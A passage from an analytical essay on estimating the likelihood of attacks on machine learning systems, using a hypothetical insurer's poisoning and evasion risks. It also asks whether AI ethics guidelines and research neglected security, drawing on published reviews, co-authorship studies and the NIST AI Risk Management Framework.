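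Many organisations don't keep thorough records. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes clients who searched for their logs for three days before reporting that they couldn't find them or had never kept them. She was discussing employees who use AI tools without permission, not attacks on models, but an investigator of either would need some of the same logs.

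These gaps mostly make attacks look rarer than they are, but misclassified incidents can make them look more common. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues described an apparent case of poisoning, in which a very common family of malware made a detection model worse. The cause was a badly configured filter, not an attack. An organisation that counted such cases as attacks would overestimate the threat, so the true number of attacks could be above or below the recorded number.

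### Attackers who change their plans

The sceptics' main argument is that attackers respond to defences, and even perfect records would not refute it. The number of attacks attempted last year depends on last year's defences, and people usually assess risk in order to change those defences.

Suppose the insurer believes that B happens only once every two years, so it spends its budget on A. Better photograph checks reduce A's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.06. If all 50 attackers kept trying, the yearly loss from A would fall from $300,000 to $30,000. But if five of them switch from photographs to the training data, the yearly loss from A falls to $27,000 and the loss from B rises from $40,000 to $440,000. The insurer's total expected loss rises by $127,000 because it relied on a frequency that was accurate when measured but changed when the attackers switched.

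Attacks can also become common quickly. Schwerdtner and colleagues observe that researchers typically find a way around a new defence within a few months. If criminals adopt such methods, an estimate based on several years of data would mostly reflect attacks that people no longer use. A new type of system has no history of attacks on which to base an estimate.

This argument is strong, but it doesn't show that attackers are unpredictable. Most of the insurer's customers who edit photographs can't reach the training data and wouldn't know what to do with it. They are more likely to try another insurer. Participants in a 2022 workshop described by Musser and colleagues expected attacks to be most common where beating a model earns criminals money or gives a state a strategic advantage. Knowing attackers' motives and access can therefore help show where they will go next, but it is much less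 useful for predicting how many will go.

When attackers adapt, both the number of attempts and their chance of success can change. Testers can measure the chance of success again after each change, but they have no equivalent test for the number of attempts. An estimate of attack frequency is most trustworthy when many unconnected people attack for small gains, since no single decision changes the total much, and least trustworthy when a few capable groups could each cause a large loss.

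### Deciding without a reliable frequency

Supporters of risk-based evaluation can accept most of this and still make decisions. One way is to estimate the likelihood as a range and check whether the decision changes within it. If a defence halved the insurer's expected loss from B, it would save $20,000 at 0.5 attempts a year and $200,000 at 5.

The insurer should buy the defence if it costs $15,000 a year and reject it if it costs $250,000, whatever the true number of attempts. At $60,000, the defence pays for itself only if there are more than 1.5 attempts a year, so the insurer needs a better estimate only in this case. Even then, it only has to judge whether the number is above or below 1.5, which is easier than estimating the number itself.

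A sceptic can reply that the range is also a guess. If the real number of attempts is 20, the $250,000 defence would have been worth buying, and the insurer could not have known this from the calculation. A range represents uncertainty better than a single figure, but it can still be wrong if an attacker does something the evaluator never considered.

Scenarios work better than a single prediction of what will happen, because they can include attackers' reactions. The evaluator describes several plausible futures and works out the losses in each.

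| Scenario | Attempts at A | Attempts at B | Loss from A | Loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 0.5 | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Somebody publishes a tool for corrupting training data | 50 | 5 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| The insurer improves its photograph checks and five attackers switch | 45 | 5.5 | $27,000 | $440,000 |

The insurer can see from the table that improving only the photograph checks could be a mistake, without having to say how likely each scenario is. But someone still has to decide which scenarios are worth spending money on, and a security team can always invent one that makes its preferred defence look essential.

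Another reply is to rank attacks by feasibility instead of frequency. An evaluator can examine the system to establish who can write to the training data or query the model. Practitioners already reason this way. When Grosse and colleagues asked why an attack was irrelevant, the most common reason for both poisoning and evasion was that outsiders could not reach the necessary data. For model stealing, the most common reason was that the attack made no sense for their use of the model, followed by outsiders being unable to query it.

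Feasibility is useful for ruling out attacks, since an impossible attack has a frequency of zero. It is less useful for ordering the rest. Many people could easily make the shop's review model rank a kettle slightly lower, but few would bother. People can also wrongly rule out an attack by overlooking insiders. Fourteen survey respondents dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't get at their data, but the most detailed poisoning case in the same survey came from workers who labeled the data.

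The replies work best together. The insurer can drop the attacks that nobody could carry out, then use ranges for common attacks such as A and scenarios for rare, expensive ones such as B. It should not report a single expected loss for B, because either $80,000 or $220,000 would imply knowledge the insurer doesn't have.

### Data that could settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has collected. To estimate the likelihood of an attack, an organisation would need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, the number of inputs its model handled, the defences in place at the time, and the evidence that each attempt was deliberate. It would also need to know what share of attacks it misses.

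A company can estimate the last figure by attacking its own system. Suppose the insurer secretly submits 40 attacks, and its staff notice eight, or one in five. Three real attacks in the records would then suggest about 15 in total, assuming real attacks are as easy to notice as the planted ones. If they are harder to notice, the true number is higher.

To estimate how often rare attacks occur, companies would have to combine their records. Suppose 100 similar insurers each face B about once every two years and notice one attempt in five. A single insurer would expect to wait ten years to notice an attempt, but together they would record about ten in a year. From those records, they could estimate the true rate at roughly 0.24 to 0.92 attempts per insurer per year, well below the 3.75 at which B overtakes A.

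Companies have reasons not to share such data. McGregor points out that accident records are useful for safety but can be evidence against a company in a liability case. He considers security data commercially easier to share, because companies already cooperate against attackers. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that AI incident records often rely on second-hand accounts. In her abstract in the same NIST document, she recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially.

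Governments have begun some work on recording and investigating AI incidents. Slides from NIST's workshop describe work on ISO/IEC 25870, a standard for what an AI incident report should contain, which draws on MITRE ATLAS and on reporting systems for medical devices. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST plans to examine how organisations should log and share information about AI incidents, but MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. An earlier NIST review of how organisations monitor deployed AI systems found repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

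More data would resolve the sceptics' objection only if somebody used it to make predictions. The insurers could record forecasts of next year's attempts at each attack before any of them changes its defences, then compare the forecasts with what happens. If the forecasts for edited photographs stayed accurate after some insurers improved their checks, the sceptics would be wrong about attacks of that kind. If attempts fell at the insurers with better checks and rose by the same amount at the others, past frequency would be a poor guide for any one company but a reasonable one for the industry.

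## Whether AI ethics neglected security, and why

In October 2020, Gupta complained that people in AI ethics gave security very little attention. He gave no figures, and "attention" could mean several things. The online shop could publish a principle that its review system will be secure, give its staff a way to check, such as posting false reviews to a private copy, or pay for research into new attacks. A field could include security in every list of principles and still have no way to test it and nobody studying it.

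### Security in lists of principles

From about 2016, governments, companies and research institutes published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 of them. They found these lists by April 2019 through collections of links, Google searches and citations. One researcher tagged the text, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethics into eleven principles.

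*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), published eight months before Gupta wrote, compared 22 major guidelines. Hagendorff counted an issue as covered only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consisted entirely of brief mentions.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) |
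| Fairness and justice | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) |
| Accountability or responsibility | 60 (71%) | 17 (77%) |
| The category that includes security | 60 (71%) | 16 (73%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) |

On these figures, Gupta seems to have been wrong about principles. The category that includes security is as common as transparency in Hagendorff's count and more common than privacy in the other count. Gupta's institute later published the 73% figure when it summarized Hagendorff's paper in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

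But both reviews grouped security with other concerns. Hagendorff's category is "safety, cybersecurity". Jobin and colleagues used non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, which also covers safety, protection, prevention and bodily or mental integrity. A company that promised only that its AI would never cause foreseeable harm would count towards the 60, even if it had never considered attackers.

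Jobin and colleagues cite 17 of the 84 documents, or a fifth, for general calls for safety and security, hacking and cyberwarfare, data security, or building security into a design. This is a rough lower estimate of how many documents discuss security. The paper may cite only examples, so the real number is probably higher and could be anywhere from 17 to about 60. Six of the 17 are cited for hacking and cyberwarfare, which the paper describes as intentional misuse. That could equally mean attacking an AI system or using one to attack something else.

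Other reviews also don't treat security as a separate category. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several, including one by Fjeld and colleagues that has "safety and security" as a single theme. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) rates frameworks on fairness, explainability, safety and auditability, with no separate rating for security. The early reviews also covered few documents compared with later ones. A 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues, cited in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), covers 200 guidelines and recommendations.

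Some governments instead combine security with privacy, as do the principles from Australia, India and New South Wales listed in *Never trust, always verify* (2022). A manager at the shop would probably take such a principle to mean keeping customers' addresses and card numbers confidential. A false review at the top of the page is a failure of integrity and exposes nobody's data. Australia's separate principle of "reliability and safety" might cover it, but readers would have to make that connection themselves.

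Gupta also wrote that when people did talk about risk, they meant risks to organisations and their reputations. The guidelines don't support this. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mainly treated harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, which affect people rather than organisations. The principle closest to reputation is trust, which appeared in 28 of the 84 documents, and the paper cites only six for the importance of customers' trust. Gupta may have been thinking of conversations inside companies, where his remark is more plausible.

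### Whether the guidelines include a method

The best counterexample to Gupta's claim is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in April 2019, 18 months before he wrote. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) describes how the guidelines move from four principles to seven requirements and then to a trial list of questions. One requirement is "technical robustness and safety", which includes "resilience to attack and security". Under that heading, the group asks developers whether they have assessed which forms of attack their system could be vulnerable to.

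That question could prompt someone to start a threat model, but it doesn't cover who would attack, what access they would have, or how likely they are to try. The shop's data scientist could honestly answer "yes" after discussing evasion with a colleague, without testing any reviews.

Most guidelines probably had less than this. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 22 guidelines he reviewed, and very few even in those (the number is one in the institute's 2022 summary). The fuller explanations were in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 34,000-word report on how people might abuse AI, which is a security topic. At the other extreme, Microsoft's principles were 75 words long, too short to describe a threat actor. Only four of the 22 guidelines discussed certifying AI products.

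Some guidelines recommended risk assessment in general terms. Jobin and colleagues report that many treated some damage as unavoidable and recommended that organisations assess and reduce the risk. Others called for tests, monitoring or outside audits. Neither review recorded whether any guideline specified threat actors or likelihoods, so the claim that the guidelines lacked a security method rests on indirect evidence: many were short, and Hagendorff found little technical material in them.

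Other AI ethics principles besides security also lacked methods for applying them. In the foreword to Gupta's October 2020 report, Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, counted more than 180 sets of "largely repetitive" principles. She wrote that many organisations had based policies on them without clearly understanding what else to do. Lu and colleagues complained in 2023 that without practical guidance, principles leave developers with little more than truisms.

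Fairness was further ahead, though. By 2020, Hagendorff could name several toolkits from large technology companies for finding and reducing bias. Lu and colleagues also found that researchers had concentrated on principles that are easy to treat mathematically, such as privacy and fairness. Robustness to attack is just as easy to treat this way, as the formula for robust accuracy shows. Security researchers had already built toolkits for attacking models, but the ethics guidelines did little to direct readers to them.

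More recent work in AI ethics borrows from security. *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh, 2023) proposes "Zero-Trust AI", based on the security practice of checking every request instead of trusting anyone already inside a network. It also proposes "AI Ethics Patching", based on the practice of repairing software flaws as people discover them. But its most detailed pattern is for reducing bias. A developer could follow that pattern carefully and still not know whether someone posing as a buyer can get a review to the top of a page.

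### Research on ethics and research on attacks

Counting publications could show whether AI ethics researchers study attacks, but the closest recent attempt instead measures the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both.

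They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and call the literature "densely insular". That description seems too strong, because 2,328 of the 4,564 researchers (51%) had both safety and ethics keywords in their work.

Their figures on distance also suggest a smaller gap. Two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps if they share a co-author, and so on. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

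| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller stress that 16.9% is below the 21.5% they would expect from randomly assigned labels, a statistically significant difference. But ethics researchers are also far apart from each other, so much of their distance from safety researchers may come from how loosely their own field is connected.

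This study has no separate category for security. Prompt injection, jailbreaking and red teaming are safety keywords, while facial recognition and surveillance are ethics keywords. Poisoning, evasion and model extraction don't appear in the printed lists. Roytburg and Miller also instructed the language model not to count protection from traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety.

The study covers 12 conferences, including one on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), but none of the general computer security conferences, where much of the research on attacks appears. It therefore can't measure how often ethics researchers work with security researchers. At most, it suggests that ethics researchers seldom write papers with people who study prompt injection, insofar as those people count as safety researchers.

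Roytburg and Miller found 890 papers from FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and 583 from AIES (AI, ethics and society), the two main ethics conferences, compared with 130 from SaTML. They don't report how many of the FAccT and AIES papers deal with attacks, which is the number that would test Gupta's claim about research.

Somebody could fairly easily estimate how many papers at the two conferences deal with attacks by reading a random sample. If 15 papers out of 300 did, the share across both conferences would probably be between 3% and 8%. The reader would need a rule for papers like *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is about attacks but argues that some of them are justified. To judge how much attention security deserves, it might be useful to compare this share with the share of recorded AI harms that involve an attacker, although attacks often go unrecorded.

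### The institute's own reports

One small example is the October 2020 report from Gupta's institute, whose chapter on risk takes up ten of about 155 pages. Not all of the chapter is about security. Besides Gupta's opening remarks, it has seven summaries. Two cover research on attacks against models, and one covers Facebook's red team. A fourth describes picking a lock by recording the sound of its key, which is a security problem but not an attack on a machine learning system. The other three cover misleading explanations, the unpredictability of AI and the slow arrival of self-driving cars.

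The risk chapter also leaves out some of the report's material on security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute put its longest piece on attacks, a seven-page summary of a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, in the privacy chapter. That piece and the four pages on attack research in the risk chapter total 11 pages, or about 7% of the report.

A low page count doesn't show that the institute neglected a subject. The chapter on bias and algorithmic injustice has only nine pages, but bias comes up in other chapters too. Page counts in a digest depend on what its editors happened to read that quarter and where they decided to put it.

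In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), the chapter is called "Risk & Security", and Gupta again wrote the opening remarks. The subject matter is still mixed, with a first research summary about neural networks that memorise secrets from their training data and a second about AI in systems where failure could cost lives. The new title shows that Gupta acted on his own complaint within about three months, but it is not evidence that anyone else in AI ethics did.

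### Explanations for the gap

The evidence so far suggests a narrower problem than the one Gupta described. Many guidelines mentioned security in some form, but few explained how to test for it. Researchers have suggested several possible causes, and others seem plausible given how the field works.

The best documented explanation is that principles rarely came with methods of any kind. Hagendorff's 22 guidelines, Gal's experience and the complaint by Lu and colleagues all support this. It explains why a manager could read a guideline and still not know how to test for evasion. But it applies to every principle, so it can't explain why people in AI ethics knew of toolkits for fairness but not for security.

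A focus on harm that needs no attacker could explain that difference. A lender's model can discriminate without anyone trying to fool it, and a researcher can check for this by comparing the lender's decisions across groups. Researchers can keep this focus even when a system does have adversaries, as in the ethical assessment of the tax-fraud detector, whose findings didn't cover people who change their transactions to avoid detection.

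The guidelines only partly support this explanation. An attack can easily cause two of the three main kinds of harm that Jobin and colleagues found, loss of privacy and bodily injury. They also cite similar numbers of documents for discrimination (seven), loss of privacy (seven), bodily harm (eight), and hacking and cyberwarfare (six). It is well established that AI ethics concentrates on victims, but the claim that this left less room for attackers is conjecture.

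Separate conferences and training may also have contributed to the neglect. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers test systems by attacking them, whereas ethics researchers audit them for bias and study how people use them. Someone trained in one method may not think of the other. But their study is about safety rather than security, and it measures co-authorship, not education, so the effect of training is conjecture. The neglect could also have caused the separation, since people with no interest in a subject don't go to its conferences. Researchers in adversarial machine learning may have had little interest in ethics either, since most of their 2020 impact statements mainly repeated their papers' conclusions.

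The evidence doesn't fit the simple explanation that ethicists regarded security as the engineers' job. Hagendorff found that guidelines most often mentioned issues for which engineers had or could develop technical solutions. Ethicists were evidently willing to take up fairness and privacy even though both involve a lot of engineering.

A better explanation is that computer security already had its own profession, standards and conferences when people began writing AI guidelines, while fairness in machine learning had very little of this. Ethicists could therefore have assumed that someone else was dealing with attacks. This is also conjecture, but it would be easy to check, because if it is right, many guidelines should refer readers to existing security standards. Those guidelines would be delegating security rather than neglecting it.

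The last possible explanation is that companies want to protect their reputations. Hagendorff argues that companies use ethics to calm critics and to persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary. That would explain why their principles are vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. It is a less convincing explanation for neglecting security, because a company also loses trust when somebody breaks into its systems, and large US companies name cybersecurity in their AI disclosures more often than anything except reputation.

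Companies also wrote only a minority of the guidelines. Nineteen of the 84 documents in the larger review came from private companies, and eight of Hagendorff's 22 came from industry. If reputation were the cause, security should be missing from company guidelines more often than from others. A fair test would have to account for industry guidelines covering fewer issues in general, an average of 9.1 compared with 10.8 for those by scientists. Until somebody makes that comparison, this explanation is conjecture too, and probably the weakest of the five.

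### After the NIST framework

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, separate from safety and privacy. From then on, a reviewer who used these categories could count security on its own.

The framework also goes beyond stating principles. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns, and it calls on organisations to evaluate security and document the results. Companies in The Conference Board's survey followed it more often than any other external framework. If Gupta means that discussions of trustworthy AI leave out security, that claim no longer holds.

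His complaint about evaluation is stronger. The framework lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate, and it contains no attack tests or estimates of how often attackers will try. For those, the shop would have to turn to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's scores or tools such as Counterfit, all produced by people who work on security. The EU AI Act makes some security duties binding, mainly for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models.

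NIST is also an odd source of evidence for a change in AI ethics, since it is a standards agency that was writing cybersecurity guides long before it wrote about trustworthy AI. The framework shows that people who already cared about security now help to define trustworthy AI. The sample of FAccT and AIES papers would be a better way to find out whether ethicists have become more interested in attacks.

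Roytburg and Miller recommend that researchers create shared benchmarks, such as one that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating different groups fairly. This suggests that the methods, at least, were still separate in late 2025. The shop's test with misleading and honest reviews could serve as a small benchmark of this kind. A defence would pass only if it kept the misleading reviews off the top of the page without pushing honest newcomers down.
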